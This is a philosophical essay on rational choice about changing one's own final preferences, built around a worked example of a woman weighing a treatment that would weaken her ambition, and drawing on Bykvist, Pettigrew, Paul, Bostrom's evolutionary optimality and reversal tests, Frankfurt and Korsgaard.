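This rule can overturn a preference that all the selves share. Bykvist often uses the example of someone deciding whether to marry, as he did earlier in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). The numbers below come from one of his abstract cases, applied here to marriage. A positive number means the person likes a life, a negative number means they dislike it, and zero means they are indifferent.

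| | Attitude to unmarried life | Attitude to married life |
|---|---|---|
| If unmarried | 0 | −2 |
| If married | 8 | 6 |

This person will prefer being unmarried whether or not they marry. Bykvist still judges marriage better for them, by 6 to 0, because they would like their married life and be indifferent to their unmarried one. In his view, how they feel about a life they aren't living is irrelevant to how good that life would be for them.

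He supports this with the example of a person who would be indifferent between two lives whichever one she led. If she led the first, she would rate both at −20, and if she led the second, both at 20. Her preferences between the lives rank them as equally good, but she would hate the first and love the second. The example shows that preferences between lives leave something out. But the woman who rates both lives at 20 could also be someone who likes whatever she gets, which is the kind of person the desire machine would produce.

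So the diagonal rule is open to the same objection. If we treat the scores as a measure of how much each Mara wants her own life, the rule recommends making her want only rank, which scores 8.0. Bykvist has a partial defence, because he assumes that the attitudes he counts are already rational, autonomous and authentic, and a desire that a surgeon installs may not be. But then the autonomy requirement, not the diagonal rule, excludes the surgery, and someone who chose the surgery freely after careful thought might meet that requirement.

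The diagonal comparison can also favor keeping an evolved taste that is no longer useful. The forager who no longer needs her taste for honey scores each climb at 0.20 with it, and would stay on the ground and score 0 without it. The later-preference rule lets her lose the taste, because afterwards she would score a climb at −0.05 and prefer to stay on the ground. Under the diagonal rule, she compares 0.20 with 0 and keeps the taste, because a taste she can easily satisfy raises her score.

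Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life he compares, so he doesn't say what to do when they conflict over time. Such conflict matters for Mara, who would start her treated life not wanting it. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues against a version of the rule that covers how well off a person is at a particular time, and tries to explain why it seems right.

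### Averaging the selves within a life

Pettigrew includes that earlier self. He treats a person as a series of selves with different values, a bit like members of a group making a joint decision. For each possible life, he averages the values that the selves in that life give it, weighted by how much each self should count. The person chooses the life with the highest average.

His main example is Aneri, who has offers to train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. Her present self values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and her later self will value that job at 10. If she goes into conservation, her values won't change, so she will still value that job at 5. Suppose her past selves don't count, her present self has a weight of α, and her later self has a weight of 1 − α. Then the police job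 is worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job is worth 5, so she should join the police if α is less than 5/7.

The same method works for Mara. Let v be the weight on her self before the treatment and 1 − v the weight on her self after it. The treated life is worth

4.4v + 6.8(1 − v) = 6.8 − 2.4v.

Without the treatment her weights never change, so every self rates the untreated life 6.0, and the average is also 6.0. She should have the treatment only if 6.8 − 2.4v is greater than 6.0, so v must be less than 1/3. When v is 1, she decides by the present-preference rule, and when v is 0, she compares 6.8 with 6.0, as Bykvist would.

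Treated Mara would rate the untreated life at only 4.0, but the calculation leaves this rating out because she doesn't exist in that life. Leaving it out makes a large difference. If her rating also counted, with the same weight as before, the value of the untreated life would fall to 6.0v + 4.0(1 − v), and Mara should have the treatment whenever v was less than about 0.64.

Averaging offers some protection against the desire machine. Suppose the machine made Mara so listless that her rank and friendship both fell to 1, and made her want exactly that. She would give the result 1.0 before and 10 afterwards. With equal weights the average would be 5.5, which is below the 6.0 she gives her current life, so she should refuse. But averaging doesn't stop the surgeon who makes her want only rank. Her life would stay the same, so her earlier self would still give it 6.0, while her later self would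 give it 8.0. The average is above 6.0 unless her later self's score gets zero weight.

### What could fix the weights

Pettigrew spends the second half of his book on how to weight different selves. He asks whether future selves should count for less, whether nearer selves should count for more, and whether past selves should count at all. In one example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and then lost all interest. On the same day, she gets an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics, which is what she wants now. If her past selves count heavily, she should join the band, even though she no longer wants to.

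Another option is to weight selves by how long they last. Suppose Mara has always had her present weights, is 35, and will live to 80. If every year of her life counts equally, v is 35/80, or about 0.44, so she should refuse the treatment. At 20 she should have accepted it, because v would have been 0.25. The cut-off falls just before her twenty-seventh birthday. If only the years still to come count, v is close to zero and she should accept at any age. Both versions give equal weight to each year they count, and it's hard to see how to choose between them without relying on some further value.

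Mara could choose v herself by asking how much she cares about the person she would become. But treated Mara might choose a different number, and deciding whose v to use would bring back the disagreement between the two simple rules in a new form. Averaging is still useful because it shows how much about v has to be settled. An adviser who thinks any reasonable v is above a half can tell Mara to refuse without knowing its exact value.

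### Whether a point means the same to both selves

Bykvist's comparison and Pettigrew's average both combine numbers from different selves, whereas each of the two simple rules scores both lives by a single set of weights.

If we double every number in a utility function, or add five to each, the agent still ranks outcomes the same way and takes the same risks to get them. Pettigrew compares this to temperature, since we shouldn't average a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one. We therefore need a reason to think that treated Mara's 6.8 and untreated Mara's 6.0 are on the same scale before we can say that the first is more than the second.

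The treatment could give Mara the same later preferences in two ways. It might weaken her wish for rank and strengthen her wish for friendship, moving the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8. Or it might only weaken her wish for rank, moving the weights to 0.1 and 0.4. In both cases she would care four times as much about friendship as about rank, so she would make the same choices. But in the second case, if a point of friendship matters as much to her as before, the treated life scores only 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 3.4 by her later weights. Her earlier self scores it 4.4, so no average of the two scores can reach 6.0, and Mara should refuse the treatment whatever v is.

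Pettigrew considers several ways to put the selves on one scale:

- **Empathy.** The economist John Harsanyi suggested that someone could imagine being each of two people in various situations and say which they would rather be. Mara could try this with her two selves, but a self with very different values may be too hard to imagine.
- **Matching the extremes.** Each self gives 0 to the worst outcome it can think of and 1 to the best. Pettigrew objects that a man could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream to himself just by imagining worse and worse tortures.
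- **Matching what stays the same.** Joining the police probably won't change how much Aneri likes chocolate ice cream or lemon sorbet, so these might serve as fixed points. But a complete description of an outcome also covers how much freedom she has, and once it does, her two selves will value it differently.

His own proposal, the Matching Intervals Solution, is to find differences between outcomes that matter equally to both selves. The two selves don't have to value any single outcome equally, but Mara would still have to find differences that matter as much to her after the treatment as before.

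The scores for Mara's two selves assume that the worst life is equally bad for both and the best life equally good. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so a life with nothing in it scores 0 and a life with 10 for both rank and friendship scores 10, whichever weights she has. If that assumption is wrong, so are the comparison of 6.8 with 6.0 and the threshold of 1/3. But Bykvist points out that if one self likes its life and another dislikes its own, we can still say which is better off without a common scale, as long as we know where each one's zero is.

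### Later preferences that nobody can know beforehand

So far Mara has known what her treated self would want and how well that life would go. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people often lack this knowledge when it matters most. Some experiences teach a person what something is like in a way nothing else could, and some, such as becoming a parent, can also change the person's core values. If Mara has cared about outranking people for as long as she can remember, she may be unable to imagine not caring, and would then have no basis for the 6.8 in these calculations.

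One reply, which Pettigrew calls the Fine-Graining Response, is to treat Mara's ignorance about her future values like any other ignorance. If she learns that 70% of similar patients would rate their new lives about 8.0 and the other 30% about 4.0, her expected score is 0.7 × 8.0 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 6.8. She can then go ahead without being able to imagine either result.

Paul answers that someone who makes a deeply personal decision this way is not choosing authentically, because figures about other people replace their own understanding of the life they are choosing. This seems too strong as a general objection. Patients use such figures when they choose between operations, and we still regard the decision as theirs. The objection is stronger when the patients in the figures differ from the chooser in ways that matter. The philosopher Sarah Moss offers a related explanation, that people facing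 these choices may not know the probabilities and so may lack the knowledge they need to decide well.

Paul's own suggestion is to decide by whether one wants to discover what the new life would be like and who one would become. Mara may well be curious about a life without the urge to compete. But her curiosity is a preference she has now, so this suggestion is the present-preference rule with one more preference to count. It also doesn't distinguish between changes, since someone could be just as curious about the desire machine.

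Reports from treated patients have a further weakness, because the treatment has already changed the preferences behind them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a worry, discussed in Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), about judging government nudges by whether people approve of them afterwards. People may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that changed their values. In Pettigrew's example, someone is firmly against adopting a child, but their government pushes them into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They come to love the child and are glad the government did it.

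Mara can learn from former patients how their careers and friendships went, and judge those facts by whatever standard she likes. But if they tell her they are glad they had the treatment, she has to remember that people leaving the desire machine would be glad too.

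## Checking whether present preferences are already the best available

Mara's present and later preferences disagree about the treatment, and neither has an obvious right to decide. An adviser might try to avoid choosing between them by appealing to evolution. Selection shaped human wants over a very long time, so perhaps it has already set her wish for rank about right, and a clinic that changes it will probably make things worse. If so, she can refuse the treatment without first deciding which preferences should prevail.

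### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this thought into a test for proposed changes to human beings, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes a change must explain why, if it would be such an improvement, people haven't already evolved to be that way. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, restated the test with updated examples.

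The challenge is worth taking seriously because nobody understands the body and brain very well. Doctors often do harm even when they only want to repair something broken, and improving something that already works is usually harder. Bostrom and colleagues mention mice that researchers genetically engineered to have better memories, but that also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

They compare evolution to a brilliant engineer to find out where the comparison fails, since a much worse engineer might still make improvements there. They don't claim that evolved traits are the best possible. They sort the possible answers to the challenge into three groups.

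Some traits are mismatched to present conditions because the trade-offs have changed since they evolved. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. A drug that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories would have done more harm than good when food was scarce, but it would suit most people in rich countries now. A drug that reduces the need for sleep is riskier, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does, so Bostrom and colleagues advise more caution.

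Sometimes a better trait is missing because selection could not produce it, or has not been able to yet. Living things probably can't make diamond, which would explain why people don't have diamond teeth. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a larger change would make them better. A smaller appendix gets infected more easily, so even if having none would be best, selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step.

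Selection is also slow. Bostrom and colleagues report that a mutation raising fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years. They describe the mutation as recessive, so it would affect only people with two copies, but their figure is right for a mutation where each copy raises fitness. A recessive one would take around ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

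The remaining possibility is that people want something that doesn't raise fitness. Contraception is the clearest example. Another is an imaginary drug that makes people more compassionate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that extra compassion would have reduced an ancestor's fitness, because compassionate people make less credible threats, spare enemies who later return, and help others who will never repay them. Someone who cares about the common good might welcome those effects.

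If nobody can think of an answer, Bostrom and colleagues recommend caution, though other evidence, such as a long record of safe use, can outweigh this concern. If the most likely explanation is that the change would do harm, they count that as a strong reason against making it. A good answer removes one reason for suspicion, but the drug might still fail or have side effects.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that the challenge assumes evolution optimises more than it does. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overestimating evolution would only make the test too cautious, so we should be more confident in a change that passes it. This is a good defence of the test when it approves a change, but not when someone uses it to defend the way people already are, because overestimating evolution would make that case look stronger than it is.

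### The sickle-cell gene

The gene behind sickle-cell disease shows how selection can get stuck. Everyone inherits two copies of this gene, one from each parent. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have some protection against malaria, but people with two have a serious blood disease that often kills them young if untreated.

Suppose people with one copy of the sickle-cell variant have a fitness of 1, people with no copies have a fitness of 0.85 because of malaria, and people with two copies have a fitness of 0 because of sickle-cell disease. Let q be the variant's share of all copies of the gene, and assume that people mate at random.

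A sickle-cell copy ends up with an ordinary copy with probability 1 − q, giving a fitness of 1, and with another sickle-cell copy with probability q, giving 0. Its average fitness is therefore 1 − q. An ordinary copy ends up with another ordinary copy with probability 1 − q, giving 0.85, and with a sickle-cell copy with probability q, giving 1. Its average fitness is 1 − 0.15(1 − q). The variant stops spreading when the two averages are equal:

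1 − q = 1 − 0.15(1 − q), so q = 0.15/1.15 ≈ 0.13.

At that point about 1.7% of babies (q²) are born with the disease, and about 23% are carriers. The assumed losses are round numbers, but the results are realistic. In 2006 the World Health Organization reported that about 24% of Nigerians were carriers and about 2% of babies there were born with the disease.

The population would do better if everyone were a carrier, since average fitness would be 1 instead of about 0.87. But carriers can't reliably pass on their carrier status. When two carriers have a child, it has a one-in-four chance of having the disease and a one-in-four chance of having no protection. If everyone were a carrier for one generation, the average fitness of their children would be 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0, or about 0.71. Selection would then bring the variant's frequency back to 13%.

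Prenatal screening could get around this by ensuring that each child has exactly one copy, and a drug might imitate the protection. Either would meet the challenge even where malaria has not declined. If malaria disappeared, selection would remove the variant, but slowly. After ten generations, the variant would still make up nearly 6% of copies of the gene, and about 0.3% of babies would have the disease.

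A trait can therefore persist in a stable balance even though some people who inherit it do very badly. Something similar could be true of wants. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of peacocks, which might all be better off with smaller tails, although a peacock that grew a smaller tail on its own would fail to attract a mate. The wish for rank may have spread in a similar way, because a person can gain rank only if others lose it. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility matters for Mara.

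Suppose everyone in her office had the treatment, kept their rank, and gained better friendships. By her present weights, a life with rank 8 and friendship 8 scores 8.0, well above the 6.0 she gives her current life. But if everyone else had the treatment and she alone kept competing, she might reach rank 10 and friendship 6, which scores 8.4. She would therefore want the others to have it without her. An enforceable agreement could solve this problem, but selection has no equivalent.

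### When the values are what would change

The sickle-cell case is easy because people want to avoid the disease before and after the intervention, whereas Mara's treatment would change what she wants.

Bostrom and colleagues think a drug that weakened status envy or competitiveness would meet the challenge. These feelings may have helped people's ancestors reproduce, but they now cause a lot of suffering, and people value happiness more than selection favoured it. To use this answer, Mara has to explain how the treatment would have reduced an ancestor's fitness, then decide whether she is willing to accept that effect. She can easily suggest an explanation, since people who competed less may have had less food or fewer mates.

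The treatment would lower her rank by 6 points and raise her friendship by 5. By her present weights, that is a loss of 3.6 and a gain of 2.0, but by her later weights it is a loss of 1.2 and a gain of 4.0. The decision is harder because she has to choose between the two sets of weights to say whether the treatment meets the challenge, and this is the choice she hoped to avoid by relying on evolution.

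Bostrom and colleagues list traits that may contribute to a good life, such as friendship, intelligence and freedom from severe pain, and say readers can substitute their own. This approach works for a memory drug, because most people's lists would give the same answer, but not for a treatment that would change which list the patient accepts.

The adviser could instead treat what was adaptive for our ancestors as the measure of what we really need. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1980) rejects this idea in *Arguments from Nature*. He distinguishes direct needs, such as the need for food, from indirect ones, which people feel only because their ancestors had some need that has since disappeared. An indirect need matters now only because people still want to satisfy it. He writes, "To be rid of the desire is to be rid of the need." If Mara's wish for rank is an indirect need, nothing in her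 biology requires her to keep it. But she still wants rank, and de Sousa's distinction doesn't settle whether she should.

De Sousa adds that different periods of evolution may have left people with conflicting instincts, so anyone who appeals to the past has to choose which part of it to follow. Every new adaptation was also abnormal when it first appeared. He thinks we can choose among possible ways to live only by using values we already have.

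The challenge still gives Mara a reason to look for evidence of the drug's side effects. Her wish for rank may be tied to her energy or her confidence, and a drug that weakened all three could leave her too listless to make friends. If her friendship score after treatment were 4 instead of 8, her untreated life would score higher even by her later weights, 4.0 to 3.6.

The warning's weight depends partly on where the wish came from. If Mara picked it up at a competitive school, natural selection did not set its strength, so we have less reason to suspect that its present level serves some hidden purpose. The drug would still act on an evolved brain, so the general case for caution would remain.

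### The reversal test

People may also resist a change just because they are used to the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. It describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

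Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity, we ask them whether it would be good to decrease it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect the bias. Bostrom and Ord argue that a quantity can take many values and few of them are local optima, so it would be surprising if the present value were one.

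Bostrom and Ord's main example is intelligence, but they also criticise a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics. The Council worried that much longer lives might lose some of their meaning, yet it didn't want to shorten lives and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord argue that it should have explained why lengthening and shortening lives would both be bad.

Such an explanation is sometimes available. Making everyone four inches taller might do no good, because clothes, vehicles and buildings suit people of the present height. Other changes risk a large loss for a small gain. An evolutionary explanation can also work, but Bostrom and Ord set demanding conditions for it. The trait must serve the same function now as in the ancestral environment and involve the same trade-offs, evolution must have had time to bring it to the best level, and the trait must affect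 human well-being in the same way it affected reproduction. They think the size of the heart relative to the body may meet these conditions. It is hard to see how anyone could show that Mara's wish for rank meets them.

To apply the test to Mara, suppose a second treatment could raise her weight on rank from 0.6 to 0.9. She would then compete harder and end up with rank 9 and friendship 1. The table shows how all three lives score under each set of weights.

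| Weight on rank used for scoring | Life with weight 0.2 (rank 2, friendship 8) | Life with weight 0.6 (rank 8, friendship 3) | Life with weight 0.9 (rank 9, friendship 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 8.2 |

Mara rejects both treatments when she judges them by her present weights. This needs no special explanation, because in every row the highest score goes to the life that matches the weights used for scoring. If she had started at 0.2 or 0.9, she would have found that level best too. The reversal test relies on local optima being rare, but when people judge their own final preferences by those same preferences, nearly every starting point is a local optimum.

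The test works better with a standard that stays fixed while Mara's weights change. Her sister might judge Mara's life by Mara's health and friendships. If the sister thinks both more and less ambition would be bad for Mara, she has to explain why 0.6 is about right. Perhaps a less ambitious Mara would earn too little to pay for their mother's care, and more ambition would ruin Mara's health. If the sister can't think of a reason, she may prefer 0.6 only because she is used to Mara as she is.

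Even then, the test gives limited support to this treatment. Bostrom and Ord point out that it is less conclusive for large changes, because the best level may lie between the current level and the proposed one. If 0.5 were best, a small reduction would help Mara, but a reduction to 0.2 might leave her worse off than she is now.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second test for people who can cite the risks or difficulties of changing the present level of intelligence as a reason to keep it. They imagine a chemical getting into the water supply and causing mild brain damage. Scientists offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage, and most people would accept it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the poisoning. It would be absurd to poison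 the water again to prevent this. If the increase is welcome then, it should also have been welcome without the poisoning.

Mara can try something similar. Suppose she takes a job at a firm whose culture would gradually raise the weight she gives to rank from 0.6 to 1.0. She gets the treatment, which lowers the weight by 0.4, so it stays at 0.6. Years later she leaves the firm, the pressure fades, and the weight starts to fall towards 0.2. She could take another drug to keep it at 0.6, or she could let it fall.

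If Mara would take the drug, her refusal of the original treatment is consistent, because she wants to keep her ambition whatever threatens it. Many people in her position would probably let it fade. If she would too, then she is refusing the treatment partly because it would make her different from how she is now, and she should ask why that matters so much to her.

Taking a drug to stay ambitious seems less absurd than poisoning the water. Nearly everyone prefers more intelligence to less, whichever level they start from, but people disagree about how much ambition is good, and their answers depend on how ambitious they already are. The double reversal test can therefore show whether Mara's attitudes are consistent, but not which level of ambition is best.

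### Reasons to favour what already exists

Both tests assume that favouring something because it already exists is a mistake. Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that doing so is sometimes not a mistake.

Nebel first considers people who think that what someone has reason to prefer depends ultimately on that person's own preferences. They can criticise a preference that rests on ignorance, but participants in these experiments often favour the status quo even when they know just as much about the alternatives. Holders of this view might instead call the preference arbitrary. Nebel replies that favouring what exists now is no more arbitrary, in itself, than favouring what is good for oneself. To show that the present state deserves no special treatment, holders of this view would need a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and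 their theory doesn't allow one.

Nebel then turns to a principle defended by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, that we have reason to preserve valuable things even when we could replace them with something equally good or better. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. The new children may be just as good as the old ones, but Job still has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. Nebel argues that someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could similarly say that either change would damage ways of life that people value now. He calls this only a partial answer to the reversal test, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the loss.

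Mara could say something similar about the career and friendships she has built around her ambition. The principle doesn't imply that 0.6 is the best weight for rank, since it would have given her a reason to keep 0.2 if she had grown up with that. It also applies only to what is valuable, so if her ambition mostly makes her cruel to junior colleagues, the principle gives her no reason to keep it. Even when she has a reason, it might be too weak. By her later weights, the treated life is ahead by 2.8 points, so preserving her present self would have to be worth more than that.

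*Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle just turns status quo bias into a theory. This objection has force only if we already know that favouring existing things is irrational, which Nebel disputes. But someone who accepts the principle mainly because it feels right should remember that people with the bias would find it appealing too.

### Experiments on attachment to the present self

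Psychologists and philosophers have tried to measure how strongly people favour the life and personality they have. Nozick's experience machine is a simulation that most people say they would refuse to enter. In the 2010 paper *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed this thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to choose whether to stay or return to reality.

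De Brigard told one group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in Nozick's experience machine. He told another group that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% chose to stay. A third group learned nothing about their real lives, and 46% stayed. If people cared above all about living in reality, far more of the third group would have left, and nearly everyone would have left for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people may refuse the machine largely because they don't want to give up the life they know.

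In 2014, the philosopher Dan Weijers followed this up by giving people a version of Nozick's original question, and 84% refused the machine. He then asked what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine much more. Just over half chose the machine for him. Because neither option was the stranger's status quo, the result supports De Brigard's explanation. But people were choosing for someone else, and they may care more about a stranger's enjoyment than about whether his life is real.

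In both studies, people may have had good reasons for their choices. Someone in De Brigard's machine may choose to stay out of love for the family they know there, even after learning that the family is simulated. Cohen's principle might support that choice. The results show that people's starting point affects what they choose, but we would need a further argument to show that it shouldn't.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take safe drugs to improve various traits, and how fundamental each trait was to who a person is. People were much less willing to improve the traits they considered fundamental. Only 9% would take a drug to become kinder and 13% to become more empathetic, while far more would take one to improve traits such as memory.

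One explanation is that people want to stay the same person. But someone may also refuse a kindness drug because they think they are already kind enough, or because most of the benefit would go to others. In another of these experiments, people were more interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling them to be who they really were than when it presented the drug as improving them. If Mara refuses the treatment, she could check whether she would still refuse it if it were described as "a drug that lets your real self come through". If the wording changes her answer, she probably hasn't yet worked out what she objects to.

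In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked whether people realise how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the previous ten years and others how much they expected these to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

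These comparisons involve different people, and the older ones might have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this for personality, the researchers used data from a separate study that had tested the same people about ten years apart. The changes it measured were close to what people remembered and larger than what people predicted. The researchers had no similar check for values, which matter more in Mara's case. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura later found that the effect was weaker in Japan than in the United States, so its size may depend on how people in a culture think about themselves.

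Mara couldn't learn which of her values are better even from a perfect forecast, because people can change for the worse. But a forecast could affect her comparison, since she has been assuming that her weight on rank will stay at 0.6 unless she has the treatment. If it would drift down to 0.4 by the time she is fifty anyway, she would then score her untreated life 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.0 and the treated one 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.6, so the untreated Mara would come to prefer the treated life too.

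## Asking what an agent endorses on reflection

So far, Mara's sums have included only two things she cares about, rank and friendship. But people also care about which desires they have. A man may be ashamed of his envy, or wish he still enjoyed the music he loved at twenty. These are second-order preferences, or preferences about what to prefer. They let an agent reject one of its own final preferences without appealing to its future self or to natural selection.

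The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made second-order preferences central to the debate about free will in 1971, using three drug addicts as examples. The unwilling addict hates his craving. As the political theorist Rostbøll points out, he does want the drug, or he wouldn't be an addict, but he doesn't want to want it. The willing addict is happy with his craving. If he found himself abstaining, he would do whatever it took to get the craving back, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on.

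If a clinic offered to remove the craving, the unwilling addict would already have a reason to accept, and the willing addict would have an extra reason to refuse. The wanton would consider only what he would gain from the treatment.

Mara may be in the unwilling addict's position. By her present weights, her untreated life scores 6.0 and her treated life 4.4, a gap of 1.6. If she now values being free of her wish for rank at more than 1.6, treatment is the better choice even under the present-preference rule. At 2.0, for example, the treated life scores 4.4 + 2.0 = 6.4. The argument that an agent will refuse to change its final preferences doesn't apply here, because it rests on the assumption that the agent cares only about what happens and not about which preferences it has.

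People can easily say they would like to be less ambitious, so Mara needs a way to check the figure. She could ask how much rank she would give up to be free of the wish, with her friendships unchanged. Each point of rank is worth 0.6 to her, so 1.6 equals about 2.7 points of rank. If she would rather have rank 5 without the wish than rank 8 with it, being free of it is worth at least 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to her. That is more than 1.6, so she should have the treatment.

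Other values can also outweigh the one that opposes a change. In the comments on *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (erratio, 2010), one reader discusses Charlie, who is depressed and cares about not being deluded. The reader thinks whether Charlie would take a pill that changed him depends on whether he has strong enough competing values, such as concern for his family, whom his depression harms.

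### Whether second-order preferences have special authority

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire, so adding one to a conflict doesn't show which desire should win. If it needs the support of a third-order desire, that desire will need support too, and so on without end. Frankfurt had suggested that a person can stop this regress by committing decisively to a desire. Watson calls this arbitrary because it only means refusing to continue to higher orders of desire (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

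Mara's calculation survives the objection because it weighs her wish to be free of ambition against her other preferences. The objection does undermine the stronger claim that second-order preferences should win however weak they are. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, an essay on intelligent machines that can rewrite their own code, Suber (2002) argues that the power to modify oneself favours the stronger desire, whatever its order. He calls agents "reform-minded" if their second-order desires are stronger than the desires they conflict with, and "reform-averse" if their second-order desires are weaker. If being free of ambition were worth only 1.0 to Mara, her treated life would score 5.4 and she would refuse treatment. A reform-averse Mara might even ask the clinic to remove her shame about her ambition instead.

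Frankfurt replied to Watson in a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", by comparing commitment to a desire with checking a sum. It is arbitrary to stop checking out of boredom, but not to stop because you are confident that you would keep getting the same answer. Similarly, a person who is wholehearted about a desire has no reservations about it and doesn't expect further thought to produce any.

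Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, argues that a desire presents a person with the problem of whether to identify with it or disown it, but doesn't automatically give him a reason to satisfy it. He imagines suddenly having a desire to kill a son he loves. He thinks it would be preposterous to say he has even a weak reason to do it. He disowns the desire, so it has no place among his priorities.

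This could change Mara's sum a lot. If she completely disowns her wish for rank, it should arguably count for nothing, even though it still motivates her. Counting only friendship, her untreated life scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and her treated life 0.4 × 8 = 3.2, so she should have the treatment even if she places no extra value on being free of the wish. But few ambitious people disown their ambition completely. Frankfurt also counts a desire as a person's own if they accept it with weary resignation, which may be closer to how Mara feels.

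Wholeheartedness can help Mara work out which preferences are hers, but not which are better. She might be wholehearted about rank now and just as wholehearted about friendship later. Philosophy Talk's *Why Not Change Your Core Self?* (2019) imagines someone who could change all their tastes overnight by snapping their fingers. Their friends and knowledge would change to match, and they would like having the new tastes. The writer would still refuse, and concludes that liking one's preferences isn't what makes them one's own. Having them for a long time doesn't seem to be enough either, since the writer has slept badly since youth and would gladly give that up. Scanlon mentions that desires may be ours because of their role in our lives or their relation to our other desires, but the new tastes could fit the new life just as well. The writer leaves open whether the refusal reflects something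 basic about being a particular person or is just an entrenched bias.

People may also be less unified than Frankfurt's ideal requires. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues that treating a harmonious self as the ideal has a substantial drawback. If Mara defends her ambition at the office and regrets it at home, she has no wholehearted view to consult. Even a lack of conflict may tell us little about whether a want is good for someone. Greenspan, a former smoker, recalls feeling little conflict about smoking.

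### Korsgaard's test

In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) asks whether a person has reason to act on an impulse, whereas Frankfurt asks whether they have any remaining reservations about it. She starts from the fact that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether they should act on it. An impulse passes her test of reflective endorsement if the person still approves of it once they understand what it is and where it came from. Korsgaard finds an early version of the test in David Hume, who thought that we would approve of our moral feelings even when judging them by those same feelings.

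A person can approve of a disposition in general without approving of it every time. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who finds a valid will that would take a fortune away from medical research and give it to a worthless nephew. The lawyer may be glad to be an honest person but wonder why she should be honest today, so Korsgaard thinks people have to test their motives case by case. Mara might approve of her ambition when it gets her through a difficult project but reject it when it tempts her to hide a junior colleague's good work. If so, a drug that weakens her ambition in every situation will also weaken it where she endorses it.

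The test needs some account of what counts as a good reason. Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks how the reflective self is supposed to work out what its reasons are. Korsgaard's answer begins with practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a doctor. Mara has a reason to weaken her wish for rank if she thinks of herself mainly as a friend, but a reason to keep it if she thinks of herself as the best engineer in the firm. Korsgaard also argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in themselves and in others. If she is right, Mara can't endorse humiliating her colleagues, but she still can't work out from this whether rank should have a weight of 0.6 or 0.2.

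### Reflection that also evolved

Frankfurt thinks whether a desire is ours depends on how we manage ourselves now, not on the desire's history. On his view, Mara should reach the same verdict whether her wish for rank came from natural selection or from a competitive school.

Korsgaard holds that a person has to consider where an impulse comes from, but that explaining why people have an impulse doesn't show that they should act on it. She imagines a theory that traces morality to powerful instincts that help preserve the species. Someone who accepted the whole theory could still ask, when facing a terrible sacrifice, why they should make it.

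But the standards people use when they reflect have a history too. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) suggests how the human capacity to govern oneself by norms may have originated. If selection shaped both Mara's wish for rank and the feelings she judges it by, their agreement may mean very little, because both could be wrong in the same way.

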